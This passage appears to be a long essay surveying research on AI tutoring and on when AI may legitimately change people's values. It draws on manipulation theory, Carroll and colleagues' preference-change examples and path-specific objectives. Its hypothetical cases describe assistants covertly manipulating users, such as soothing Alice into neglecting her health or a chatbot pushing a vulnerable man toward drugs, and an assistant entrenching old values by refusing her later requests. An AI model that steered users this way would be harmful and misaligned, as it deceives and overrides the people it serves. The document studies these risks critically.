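Programs built for teaching have also done well. In *StudentBench* (2026), 2,383 people prepared for the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school, with an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. AI tutoring worked about as well as expert human tutoring, and one AI tutor cost about half a cent per percentage point gained, compared with $4.81 for a human. The trial measured only answers to GRE questions, though, so part of the gain may be exam technique. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) describes a physics trial in which undergraduates learned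 more at first from a carefully designed AI tutor than from active classroom teaching. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, by De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, reports a gain of 0.31 standard deviations in Nigeria after six weeks of after-school English lessons with an AI tutor. Teachers led the sessions, so they deserve part of the credit.

### Who does the work

Whether AI helps or harms learners seems to depend mostly on whether they still have to do the thinking. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students who had AI write for them produced much better essays than students without AI, but lost that advantage when they wrote alone a week later. Students who had used AI to explain things kept their advantage on the test, though these groups were self-selected.

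Better evidence comes from experiments that give everyone the same AI and randomly vary how people use it. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments. In four of them, steering learners away from having the AI do the work raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. The successful methods included withholding answers, requiring students to take notes and giving them a fixed sequence of prompts. In one of the other two, written advice stopped some students from pasting in questions but didn't raise their exam marks.

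Another approach is for the person to do the task and the AI to give feedback. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports a trial in which 968 people practised responding to others with empathy while an AI commented on their attempts. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations, a large effect. The same review notes that the tutor and the ordinary chatbot in the Turkish trial used the same model with different instructions. Any company could make that change, but one that earns more when people come back for answers may not want to.

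The choice of exercises also matters. In a five-month Python course in Taipei, every student had the same AI tutor, but for some, a second program chose problems to suit their level. Those students scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on the final exam. According to The Hechinger Report, beginners gained most, and all the students had volunteered. The researchers equated the gain with six to nine months of schooling, but the tutor's inventor, Angel Chung, acknowledged that her conversion was "not a perfect estimate," according to WSB-TV.

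Teachers can also rely too much on AI. Alp Sungu, who worked on the earlier Turkish trial, has since followed 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils at a chain of Turkish private schools. He told FutureEd that teachers seemed to be using AI to produce homework and lesson plans with very little thought of their own, and that the quality wasn't good enough. The draft study has not yet been peer-reviewed.

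### Children

In the ALEKS records, time spent on word problems fell by 31% in high school and 9% in middle school, but didn't change among ten- and eleven-year-olds. Rismanchian and colleagues think this is because older pupils are freer to use AI unsupervised, so younger children may not have had the chance yet.

There is much less research on younger children. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration* cites one study in which primary pupils got better at word problems with a specially built chatbot, and calls it promising but not enough to generalise from. It also warns that small children are probably worse than older ones at noticing a chatbot's mistakes. A British trial, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), gave secondary pupils an AI tutor under human supervision, which is a sensible way to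 test one but provides little evidence about a child using a tablet alone.

Talking toys and AI companions raise a different problem, because a small child may be learning from them what a conversation or a friend is like. A companion that never gets bored or wants its own turn might give a shy child useful practice. It might equally let her avoid other children, who do want a turn, so that she learns to get on with the toy instead of with them. Both outcomes are plausible, but neither has long-term evidence. A child who was four when ChatGPT came out is now about eight, so no study could have followed children from nursery to adolescence with chatbots like these.

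The tutoring trials are short too, lasting from one session to five months. Their length matters more for children than for adults. A doctor whose observational skills have declined can practise them again. But a child who never learns to work through a difficult page doesn't know what she is missing, and she loses some choices before she is old enough to make them.

### A student's reasons to learn

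Even a perfect tutor can't help a student who sees no point in learning, and Gao models how much a student chooses to learn when she can use an AI. Problems are ranked by difficulty from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest). The AI can attempt every problem up to difficulty d and gets each right with probability p. The student chooses to learn everything up to level a, and learning more takes more effort. Together they solve a share (1 − p)a + pd of all problems if she stops below d, and a share a if she goes beyond it.

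Below the AI's level, learning a little more therefore adds only 1 − p, because her knowledge matters there only when the AI is wrong. Above that level, it adds the full amount. For example, suppose that d = ¾ and that learning up to level a reduces her payoff by a²/2.

| AI she can use | How much she learns | Problems solved with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | Everything | 100% |
| Right half the time | Half or everything, equally good | 62.5% or 100% |
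| Right 80% of the time | A fifth | 64% |

She and the better AI together solve fewer problems than she would have solved alone. She is still better off by her own measure, because she has saved so much effort. If the AI then disappears, she can solve a fifth of the problems.

The middle row shows why Gao expects a gap to open between students. A classmate who finds learning slightly easier would learn everything, and one who finds it slightly harder would learn about half. Hardly anyone would stop just below or just above the AI's level.

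The example leaves out that AI can also reduce the effort of learning. Gao shows that if it does so most for difficult material, students may learn more than they would have without it. The trials suggest that both effects occur, but the model can't be used to determine which is stronger.

The paper's model suggests how a teacher could respond to students who trust AI too much. If they think it is right with probability q when the true probability is p, the teacher should let them use it for a share p/q of the marks. A class that expects 90% accuracy from an AI that is right 60% of the time should do a third of its graded work without it. If the class judges the AI's accuracy correctly, the formula lets them use it for all their graded work. This result follows from the assumption that students value solved problems and saved effort but gain nothing from understanding something themselves,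 which should bother anyone who fears people are becoming only useful.

### Nobody needs the pupils

The fear of cultivation assumes that somebody powerful will need people to be good at something, while the opposite worry is that nobody will. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation. If AI supplies these instead, the pressure to serve people weakens, even if no AI system plots against them. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's essays on the "intelligence curse" compare this to the resource curse, the tendency of some oil-rich states to neglect their citizens because their money comes from oil rather than from their citizens' work.

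Schools are an obvious place for the neglect to begin. A government pays for a child's education for a dozen years or more and gets much of the money back in taxes over the next forty. If AI did most of the work, the government wouldn't get that money back, and a finance minister looking for savings would have a reason to cut spending on schools.

But states have often taught people for other reasons. Under Sweden's church law of 1686, everyone was expected to learn to read so they could read scripture. Prussia made schooling compulsory in 1763 partly to raise pious and obedient subjects. These cases are only partly reassuring, because both states still wanted something from their pupils, and raising children to be obedient is itself a kind of cultivation.

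The schooling of disabled children is a better counterexample. Since 1975, American federal law has entitled every disabled child to free and suitable schooling, including children who will never earn a wage. Their parents sued and lobbied for it, and the children's economic value had little to do with the result.

Oil states are a direct test of the comparison. Kuwait and Qatar live largely on oil and gas, and both give their citizens free schooling, so a government that can do without its people's taxes does not necessarily close the schools. Qatar's pupils score below the average for rich countries in international tests, which fits a milder version of the argument, in which governments keep the schools open but care little how well they teach. But many other things affect test scores, and Norway, which was already a democracy when it found oil, has good schools.

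Political power seems to protect people in these cases more than usefulness does. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that political power depends on usefulness, because a government that needs soldiers, clerks and nurses can't ignore them all at once. I don't think we can settle this by looking at existing states, because they all still need people to run them.

Neglect and cultivation could also happen at the same time. Gao observes that AI learns from people as well, so if too few of them know more than it does, its own progress may stall. AI companies would then want a steady supply of new experts. But a company that paid for ten years of someone's training might lose her to a competitor, so each would rather have somebody else pay. A company that did pay would be looking for a few thousand very good students, and would have no reason to care whether the rest could read.

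## When is it acceptable for an AI to change a person's values?

Everybody's values come partly from other people. Parents teach children to share, teachers try to make pupils care about evidence, and a therapist may help a client stop craving a stranger's approval. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) traces the deliberate shaping of desires back to Aristotle, who thought moral education should train them by habit. People's own choices also change their values. They often value something more after choosing it over an alternative, particularly if they weren't sure what they wanted. An AI that talks to someone every day for years will almost certainly affect what that person cares about, and a rule against this would forbid most conversation.

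But the fact that some influence is unavoidable doesn't excuse every kind of influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of Jones, who is travelling to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that passengers can't help bumping into each other. Jones takes advantage of this to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes, which he could have avoided even though some bumping was inevitable.

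Alice's AI assistant soothed her worries about her health until she was content to eat badly. Her case is useful for working out which changes are acceptable, because Carroll and colleagues also describe a version in which the assistant doesn't soothe her. She simply changes her mind and asks for fast food, and the assistant has to choose between her old instruction to refuse it and her new request.

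If the assistant soothed Alice by falsely telling her that her blood tests were fine, few people would defend the deception. The case is harder if it told her only true things, such as that one burger does little harm and that worrying spoils sleep, but always chose the ones that calmed her. After a year she still knows that her diet may shorten her life, but she no longer minds much, so her values have changed even though her beliefs are accurate.

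### Which Alice should decide?

If somebody asks Alice whether the change was acceptable, her answer depends on when they ask. *Choosing for changing selves I*, a post on a Cardiff University blog, describes the same problem for people deciding whether to become parents. They may expect having a child to change what they value, so they have to decide whether to go by their current values or their later ones.

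A good reason to favour the later values is that people often can't judge an experience until they have had it. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in his essay *Paternalism* (1972), described parents' restrictions as a wager that the child will eventually see the point of them. A girl who hated her piano lessons may be grateful for them at thirty.

An assistant can't fairly bet on a person's later approval if it can also produce that approval. Alice's assistant made her content, and she approves because she is content. A more persuasive assistant might have turned her into a strict dieter who was just as grateful, so her thanks are poor evidence that the assistant chose well. Regret would be better evidence, because if Alice came to resent the change despite the assistant's soothing, it would be hard to say that the assistant had manufactured her complaint.

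The earlier Alice, whom the assistant hadn't yet influenced, might have been horrified by what happened. But earlier selves can be wrong too. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot that has learned his present preferences and keeps serving them. If he starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

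Another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is about a man called Derek whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy. His AI assistant can motivate him to become one, but he will then dislike being a poet. An assistant that followed only his earlier wishes would keep urging him to write poems for the rest of his life.

Carroll and colleagues also consider giving each of a person's possible selves a veto. The assistant could then influence Alice only if every version of her, including those it might create, was at least as happy with the result as with being left alone. This rules out the soothing, because the first Alice objects. But few people could get help to change under such a rule. An AI trainer couldn't get tired Diana off her couch, for example, because tired Diana would object. The rule would even give a veto to the conspiracy theorist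 Bob might become, so a self that only manipulation could produce would have a say in how the system treats him.

Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, suggest asking people about their meta-preferences as well as what they want. A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences to have. For example, a man may have racist reactions and wish he didn't. People also have preferences about how their preferences form. The same man might welcome therapy but object if somebody cured him by slipping a drug into his tea. On this view, a change is permissible if the person wants both the new preference and the method.

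This explains why therapy is usually acceptable, since the client comes in order to feel differently. It also counts heavily against Alice's assistant. She had told it which of her future wishes to ignore, and it worked on her until she no longer wanted them ignored.

Yet Alice may have had more than one meta-preference. Perhaps she also wished she worried less, and the assistant granted that wish. Perhaps she gave her instruction in a panic after seeing a doctor. Franklin and colleagues accept that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary one. They also don't think the matter can be settled by asking what Alice would want after calm reflection with all the facts. Some people feel most themselves when they are emotional, so deciding to trust the calm self is already a meta-preference.

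Meta-preferences can also change under influence, as Alice's did. Alice is now content and doesn't wish she cared more about her health. Her meta-preferences are therefore a useful test only if somebody recorded them before the assistant began to affect them.

### Influence that she can't see

Another approach is to look at how the assistant changed Alice. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentional, hidden influence on someone's decision that exploits a weakness in how she makes decisions. The influence is hidden if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to understand her own choice. Persuasion offers her reasons and coercion takes away her options, but in both cases she usually knows what is happening.

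One objection to hidden influence is that people can't allow for an influence they don't notice. For example, a user named Alice would discount a seller's praise for his own burgers. She can see that her AI assistant is reassuring her, but she doesn't know that its training favoured reassurance because reassured people are more satisfied, so she accepts its comfort as she would a friend's.

Critics of this definition point out that nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure seem manipulative even though they are easy to notice. Susser and colleagues reply that these are usually failed attempts at manipulation by people who meant to hide what they were doing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, another possibility is that only the intention behind the influence needs to be hidden. This describes Alice's situation better, although it isn't clear whether anyone had a hidden intention.

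Hidden influence can also do good. A cafeteria manager who puts the salads at eye level gets people to eat better without their noticing. Susser and colleagues think this is plausibly manipulative but allow that the benefit might justify it. If Alice had asked her assistant to list healthy restaurants first without mentioning it, she would have consented to every nudge even though each one was hidden.

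*Autonomy and online manipulation* argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so whether a technology reduces people's autonomy has to be tested by experiment. A shopper might buy a kettle because of a fake countdown timer and still be in charge of her life in every important way. Proof that the assistant manipulated Alice into one bad dinner wouldn't show that she had lost control of her diet, though a year of such dinners would be stronger evidence.

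In their 2023 paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues distinguish four things people may mean by the word, without settling on one definition.

| Axis | What it measures | Alice's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Whether changing her raised its reward in training | Yes |
| Intent | Whether it reasoned or planned about the effect on her | Unknown |
| Covertness | How unaware she was of the way it was trying to change her | Largely unaware |
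| Harm | Whether she would have been better off without it | Probably, since her health suffered, but she is calmer |

Intent is particularly hard to establish. On one definition, modelled on criminal law, a system intends a result if it had other options, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause the result, and benefited from it. The assistant could have encouraged Alice instead, could observe how satisfied she was, and was rewarded for her satisfaction. It is harder to tell whether the assistant foresaw the change in her, because developers can't easily find out what a language model expects to happen.

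The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that a human manipulator needn't be aware of intending to manipulate, as long as he is pursuing some aim and is reckless about how he achieves it. A company that trains an assistant to satisfy people and never checks what this does to them could be manipulative in her sense, even if the assistant has no intentions.

The other axes have difficulties too. A researcher who asks Alice whether her assistant has changed her may prompt her to say yes. Harm is hard to measure because, without the assistant, she might have given up her diet anyway and been miserable about it. Measuring it also requires a view of what makes someone better off. Carroll and colleagues mention that many more people become organ donors when that is the default. Some would call this a beneficial manipulation, while others would say it harms people by bypassing their judgement.

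### Where a preference came from

Suppose Alice has a neighbour, Ruth, who has the same illness and eats the same food. After months of thought, Ruth decided she would rather enjoy her meals than live as long as possible. The two women now want the same things for what sound like the same reasons. If only Ruth's preference is really her own, the difference must be in how each woman came to hold hers.

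John Christman proposed a test of this kind in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991). Roughly, a preference is a person's own if she didn't resist its development when she paid attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had. Nothing must have impaired her ability to reflect, and she must be minimally rational and not deceiving herself. Suppose somebody had shown Alice the record of her conversations after three months and explained how the assistant's training worked. If she would then have stopped the change, her new attitude isn't autonomous, however happy she is with it now.

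Christman's test is harder to rig than later endorsement, because it concerns the process as well as the result. But its result depends on when Alice reads the record. She might have been outraged in the third month and amused in the eleventh. Christman could say that by the eleventh month the soothing had impaired her ability to reflect. Her assistant's makers could answer that she was reflecting better now that she was no longer frightened. Deciding between them would require knowing whether the soothing had impaired her reflection or improved it, which the test was supposed to settle. People also resist processes that they have good reason to go through, as many drinkers do when their families first suggest treatment.

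Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is about preferences that adapt to what is possible. Its title comes from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. In adaptive preference formation, a person stops wanting what she can't have, through a process she isn't aware of. Elster contrasts this with character planning, in which a person deliberately trains herself to want what is within reach. Alice's change looks like the fox's. Dieting was hard, and with the assistant's help she stopped minding that she had failed at it. One way to check would be to make healthy eating easy for her, perhaps by having a friend cook for her every night. If she began to care about her health again, her indifference was probably an adaptation to failure.

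Adaptive preferences are a serious political issue. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholars who refuse to take preferences about work, care or obedience at face value when people formed them under inequality. For example, a woman may say she has no interest in a career that her family would never have allowed.

But adapting is often sensible. A runner who loses the use of his legs and comes to love chess isn't deceiving himself, and it would be insulting to tell him that his love of chess is a defect. The fox's mistake seems to be that he wrongly explains his own attitude. Franklin and colleagues report a related argument by the philosopher Ben Colburn that hidden influences undermine autonomy because they prevent people from correctly understanding why they have a preference. Alice might say that she has grown out of worrying, when part of the real explanation is that her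 calm earned reward. Yet hardly anybody can explain why they love certain music, so most people's tastes would fail a strict version of this test.

### What is good for her, whatever she wants

Since the assistant can influence Alice's opinion of the change, one could set her opinion aside and ask whether she is better off, or whether she has become a better person. Some measures, such as her blood pressure, don't depend on how content she is. Public health works partly on this basis. Kanwal and Tran note that it treats the desire to smoke, for example, as a product of addiction, misinformation and exposure, and therefore as something to change.

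Concern for Alice's welfare explains much of what is disturbing about her story. Few people would object if the assistant had soothed away a pointless fear of the number thirteen. Concern for welfare is also a reason to help people like Charlie, whose present wishes are part of the problem.

But nobody has a way to measure how many years of life peace of mind is worth. Ruth weighed the two for herself and chose peace of mind. An assistant that relied on its maker's idea of a good life would have to overrule either Ruth's choice or Alice's first instruction.

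Judging by welfare alone would also permit too much. Suppose the assistant had secretly frightened Alice into eating vegetables by choosing the most alarming true stories about heart disease. She might live ten years longer, but there would still be something wrong with how it treated her. A doctor who did this would affect only one patient, whereas a company could do it to millions of people at once and push them all towards the same idea of how to live.

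### Learning to care about something new

People sometimes set out to acquire new values, and an AI could help or hinder them. The abstract of *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop paper, describes two resulting duties for AI systems: not to cause illegitimate changes in people's values, and not to prevent legitimate ones.

Ammann argues that the legitimacy of a value change depends on how it happens, not on whether the new value is good. People often judge governments the same way, accepting that a properly elected one is legitimate even if they dislike its policies. A change in values is more legitimate the more the person determines it herself, and the more able she is to slow, stop or redirect it.

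A man who is bored by jazz but suspects he is missing something might go to concerts for weeks until he loves it. A woman might love jazz because her cult used drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. They end up with the same taste, but only the man was in charge of how he got it. A third person might become obsessed with jazz after a video app kept recommending clips of it. He didn't choose to develop the interest, and the app may have made it hard to stop watching, but nobody forced him to watch. On Ammann's account, a change in values can be more or less acceptable, and this last one falls somewhere in the middle.

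The man at the concerts raises an old puzzle, which Callard (2018) sets out in *The Problem of Self-Creation*. If his new values follow from his old ones, he isn't really changing, only working out what he already was. If they don't, it is hard to see how the change could be his own work.

In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, Callard (2017) distinguishes two ways to make progress. A self-cultivator picks up habits, skills or desires that serve the values she already has. An aspirant acquires new values through her own efforts. For example, a man who aspires to appreciate jazz can't yet say what is good about it, but he has a dim sense that something is, and Callard thinks this is enough to guide him. A student who takes a music course because it is an easy credit has no such sense, even if he goes to the same concerts.

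Alice could have made her first request as a self-cultivator, if she just wanted to protect her health, or as an aspirant, if she hoped to become someone who enjoyed cooking and walking for their own sake. Either way, she was not working towards indifference to her health. She could have stopped using the assistant at any time, but she didn't know she had any reason to.

Her request is also a problem for Ammann's account. Alice asked the assistant to refuse *any* later request for unhealthy food, so she was deliberately giving up the power to change course. People reasonably do this, as when a man hands over his car keys before drinking. If legitimacy requires that she can always change course, an assistant that obeyed her would be acting illegitimately. A possible compromise is to let people bind themselves but allow them to cancel after a delay. Alice might have to give two weeks' notice,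 which would keep her from acting on a sudden craving but not on a settled change of mind.

#### Blocking a change

An assistant with no way to revise the values it protects could also wrong Alice by holding her to old ones. Ten years later, Alice may have recovered and come to think that she was too frightened of food and that eating with her friends matters more than she used to believe. If the assistant still refuses to book their favourite restaurant, it hasn't changed her values, but it is preventing her from living by values she developed for herself, and it may discourage her from developing them further. Carroll and colleagues call this kind of entrenchment reward lock-in. They warn that periodically relearning her preferences might not help, because a person whose values an AI has entrenched may simply repeat them.

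An assistant could also block change without refusing anything. If it recommends only hobbies that match what someone already likes, she may never find one that would have surprised her. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls it value capture when simple measures replace richer values. An assistant that turned Alice's wish to be healthy into a calorie count might lead her to care about the count. She would then pay less attention to her sleep or friendships, and so be less likely to notice what the count left out.

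An AI system wrongs a person by blocking a change in her values when she is pursuing that change, or would have made it if the system hadn't narrowed what she could see. Merely failing to introduce someone to jazz doesn't wrong him, since there are many things he might have come to love. Blocking is objectionable because people have often been wrong about what is valuable, and they need room to find out. John Stuart Mill gave the same reason for tolerating unpopular opinions in *On Liberty* (1859).

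### Does it matter why?

Cultivation can do people good, but its purpose might still make it wrong. Suppose Alice's assistant gets her to enjoy vegetables and long walks. It explains its methods, she agrees to them, and she becomes healthier. But the company designed the programme because people who go for walks wear its wristband all day and produce twice as much data. It is not obvious that anyone has wronged her.

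Immanuel Kant argued in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that one must never treat people merely as means, but always at the same time as ends. The word "merely" matters because people can use each other without wronging each other, as when a teacher earns her living from her pupils and they use her to learn French. One of Kant's examples of using someone merely as a means is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it when he knows he won't. The lender can't possibly agree to what the borrower is really doing.

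This suggests asking whether Alice could agree to the arrangement if she knew its purpose. Parents know that teachers are paid and still send their children to school. Alice might be happy to trade her data for better health, in which case the company is like the teacher. If the company doesn't tell her about the data because it expects her to refuse, it is using her merely as a means, even though she is healthier as a result.

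T. M. Scanlon's *Moral Dimensions* (2008) contains the best argument that purpose matters less than this. Scanlon argues that a person's reasons for doing something usually don't affect whether it is permissible, though they do affect what other people should think of him. For example, a surgeon who cares only about his fee is still allowed to operate on a patient who needs surgery. By this reasoning, if the change in Alice was open, wanted and good for her, the company's interest in her data doesn't make it wrong. Any wrong lies in hiding the data collection, which would be wrong even if her values had stayed the same.

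Scanlon seems right about a single, finished act. But an assistant goes on influencing Alice for years, and its purpose affects what it will do next. For now, the company and Alice both gain from her walks. If it turns out that anxious people check their wristbands more often, the company will have a reason to make her anxious, and further training may push the assistant in that direction without anyone deciding on it. As soon as the company's interests diverge from Alice's, a helpful programme can become what Franklin and colleagues call "sludge", which means techniques that serve the person exerting the influence at the target's expense, such as making a subscription slow and complicated to cancel.

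Teachers have mixed motives too. A teacher paid per lesson has a reason to teach slowly, and one whose bonus depends on exam results has a reason to teach only what is in the exam. Schools deal with this through inspectors, a published syllabus and parents who can complain. Alice has no such protection unless outsiders can examine what her assistant is trying to achieve. It would help to ask its makers whether they would continue the programme if it stopped doing her any good. Such checks would be needed even if the makers had good intentions because, as Sparrow argues, people can't contest the power that even a kind keeper has over them.

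### Children

Now suppose that Alice is eight. Her parents decided that she should eat well, and the assistant soothes her whenever she worries about it. Most of the tests work badly here because a child has few settled values or meta-preferences to consult, and the assistant will have helped shape the adult who later approves or disapproves.

In *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980), Joel Feinberg argued that children have some rights which adults must hold in trust until the children are old enough to use them. For example, a small child can't choose a career or a religion, but somebody can violate her right to choose one later by making the choice impossible in advance. One of his examples was *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), in which the United States Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. The children were well prepared for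 Amish life but poorly prepared for most others.

By this standard, an assistant may greatly influence a child's tastes as long as she will be able to revise them later. Introducing her to chess is harmless. Leaving her unable to concentrate, tolerate worry or disagree with a machine is much worse, because she would need those abilities to question anything else the assistant taught her. The same applies to schooling that teaches children to use one company's product and little else.

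The idea of an open future is vaguer than it sounds, as the philosopher Claudia Mills has argued. No upbringing keeps everything open. A child who practises the violin for three hours a day will never be a gymnast, and one who tries everything for a week may never get good enough at anything to love it. Parents cannot be neutral either, since a childhood without religion is also a particular kind of childhood. Feinberg's standard is therefore most useful for identifying the worst cases, where a child loses abilities that almost any adult life requires.

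Feinberg also faced the problem that parents are meant to protect the interests of an adult who doesn't exist yet, and who she becomes depends on how they raise her. He replied that children help shape themselves from early on, and do more of it as they get older. This is a reason to judge a child's AI assistant by whether it leaves more of that shaping to her each year.

Another worry is scale. Parents shape their children as deeply as any machine could, but they do it in millions of different ways, and a child from one family meets children from others. If one AI assistant helped raise a large share of a country's children, its mistakes would be the same everywhere, and the children might have few friends who could show them an alternative.

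### Where the tests agree

The tests can be compared on five cases. The first is based on the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained, but the user is imagined as a real person who had wanted to stay off drugs, came to harm and regretted it.

| Case | Endorses it later | Wanted it beforehand | Open about its influence | In control of the change | Better off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot picks out a vulnerable man and encourages him to take drugs | No | No | No | No | No |
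| The assistant soothes Alice | Yes | No | No | Partly | Probably not |
| It secretly frightens her into eating well | Probably | The result, but perhaps not the method | No | No | Yes |
| It holds her to her first request for ten years | No | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear |
| It helps her to eat well by methods she chose and can stop | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first case fails every test, and the last case passes them all. We do not need a theory of autonomy to forbid an AI from exploiting a weakness it has detected in a person, when this goes against the person's known wishes, harms them, and leaves them with regrets.

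The soothing does badly on every test except later endorsement, which is also the test the assistant can most easily influence. Companies that train on users' approval rely on something close to that test. If they also recorded what people said they wanted beforehand, they would have at least some evidence that the assistant hadn't produced. A system trained to satisfy any single test might still learn to get around it.

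People who agree about the facts can still disagree about the other two cases. Someone who cares most about how Alice's life goes will be inclined to forgive the assistant for secretly frightening her, while someone who thinks her life is hers to run will not, even if the fear adds ten years to it. Believing in autonomy doesn't settle whether the assistant should hold her to her request, because her past and present decisions about her own life conflict. An AI company can avoid some of these disputes by telling Alice what its assistant is doing and giving her a way to stop it, but it still has to decide what the assistant should do when she asks it in advance not to listen to her.

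## Can a system help people without steering them?

An assistant rewarded for Alice's satisfaction, now or later, can gain by changing her. An obvious fix is to judge everything it does by the values she had at the start. When Alice asked for help with her diet, she didn't value being soothed, so the assistant would gain nothing by soothing her. In a 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues examined this rule and five others meant to solve the same problem. Each of the six either lets a system steer people in ways they may not want or leaves it able to do very little.

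### Holding people to their original values

This rule doesn't even stop an assistant from changing people. In the paper's example, an assistant following the rule turns Derek, who wants to be a poet, into a man who scores each further step of a poet's life at −10. His new scores don't count under the rule, so the assistant keeps serving his old ambition and makes him miserable as a side effect.

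In another of the paper's examples, a man wants to drink two units of water a day but always falls one short of his target, so he drinks one. An assistant that goes by his original wish has a reason to frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three. He then drinks two, which scores 0 instead of −1 by his original preferences. It scores −5 by his new preferences, because he is anxious and still missing his target.

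The same rule can also cause lock-in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his values, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he recovers, it will push him back toward them. Carroll and colleagues describe a less obvious case in a cooking game where players come to enjoy whatever they do. One player starts out caring only about serving finished dishes. If he puts an onion in a pot, he will begin to like that too and spend less time serving. A robot partner that goes by his original tastes therefore has a reason to keep him away from the onions, even when adding one would raise the team's score.

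Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled lock-in across a society where everybody has an assistant. Each simulated person adapts to a changing world at rate w. Each assistant keeps a record of its user's past values, updates it at rate λ, and pulls the user towards it with strength α. For a single user, if the values that suit the world shift at a steady speed v, the user's own values trail behind by

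lag = (v/w) × (1 + α/λ)

Without the assistant, the lag would be v/w. At the model's default settings, where α and λ are both 0.1, the assistant doubles it. If the record updated ten times more slowly, the lag would be eleven times as long as without the assistant. Users might not notice, because the gap between their values and the record depends on how fast the record updates, not on how hard it pulls. They would keep trusting an assistant that was out of date in the same way they were.

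The model contains no data from real people, and it assumes that at any moment some set of values suits the world best. If the world began to reward cruelty, the lag would be protective. Tomašev and colleagues say they make no claim about which values people ought to have, so their result is a warning about slow adaptation and can't be used to decide when adapting would be good.

### Five other rules

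The table gives the best strategy under five of the six rules in four of the cases from Carroll and colleagues. In these cases, Bob has not yet become a conspiracy theorist, Diana is tired, and the reader still trusts the news feed.

| What counts | Bob | Derek | Diana | The reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Leave her on the couch | Show clickbait |
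| Values as they would have evolved without the AI | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Leave her on the couch | Show clickbait |
| Satisfaction now, with influence banned | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Leave her on the couch | Show proper news |
| One step at a time | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Leave her on the couch | Show clickbait |
| Approval by every version of the person | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Leave her on the couch | Show proper news |

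Serving the values a person would have developed without the AI is meant to leave room for growth. But Derek would have kept his ambition if left alone, so the assistant still serves that ambition and he still ends up an unhappy poet. The rule also prevents the system from helping people develop better than they would have by themselves. If a lonely teenager was going to grow bitter, the system would have to serve that bitterness.

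A ban on influence lets a system satisfy people's existing values only if those values develop exactly as they would have without the system. This protects Derek, but a tutor would break the ban if the lessons led a pupil to enjoy algebra. In most of the paper's cases, the only strategy the ban allows is to do nothing.

Judging a system one step at a time removes the reward for persuading people gradually. It doesn't remove the reward for clickbait, which works immediately, and it makes the system worse at any task that needs planning.

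The table leaves out one rule, which is to privilege one set of values, such as those Alice would have if she were fully informed and free of bias. The philosopher Roderick Firth described an ideal observer of this kind in 1952 and thought it would have to know everything, so nobody can consult one. Designers would have to choose the values themselves, and they couldn't derive the choice from a formula. Most people would favor the values Bob had before he saw the conspiracy theories and those Diana had after she had exercised, but a rule based only on the numbers can't distinguish the two cases. Even a reasonable choice can go wrong, since Derek becomes a poet again if the designers privilege his ambition.

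The last rule gives every possible version of a person a veto over any strategy that is worse for that version than doing nothing. The system picks a strategy that no version vetoes and that can't be made better for one version without becoming worse for another. Doing nothing is never vetoed, and often every other strategy is. Bob's natural self scores each push towards conspiracy theories at −100 and being left alone at 10, so he vetoes every push, however much his other self would enjoy it. A more persuasive system could turn people into more different versions of themselves, each with a veto, so the rule would become stricter as systems improved.

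Requiring unanimity isn't always safe, either. It lets the assistant frighten the man about dehydration, because every version of him would rather drink two units of water than one. None of them can say whether he would rather be calm, because people in this model can score what a system does but can't directly score which person they become. Carroll and colleagues list the absence of such meta-preferences among the model's limitations.

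They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without any theory of how to help someone whose values change. That is a fair reason to aim for acceptable rather than perfect help. But a friend who talks Diana into going for a run knows her, can see when to stop, and isn't doing the same to a million other people.

### Removing the reward for influence

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, suggested a way to avoid choosing between a person's values. Designers mark some part of the world, such as a user's preferences, as "delicate", meaning that it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. In training, the system is scored on what its action achieves, but as if the delicate part had developed the way it would have under some default action, so the system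 gets no credit for changing that part.

They illustrate this with a robot that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but somebody is standing on it, and the robot could push them into a river. An ordinary robot does so and collects the 10 points. The modified robot calculates its score as though the person were still standing there, so pushing them gains it nothing and it takes the long path. It still responds to where the person actually is, so if they fall into the river by accident, it takes the short path.

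The researchers then used the simulated news service built by Krueger and colleagues. They marked users' interests, but not their loyalty, as delicate, so the recommender could still earn credit for winning loyal readers. Users' interests drifted more slowly than under ordinary training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Some drift remained because the simulation makes users more interested in whatever they see. Even random recommendations changed their interests somewhat.

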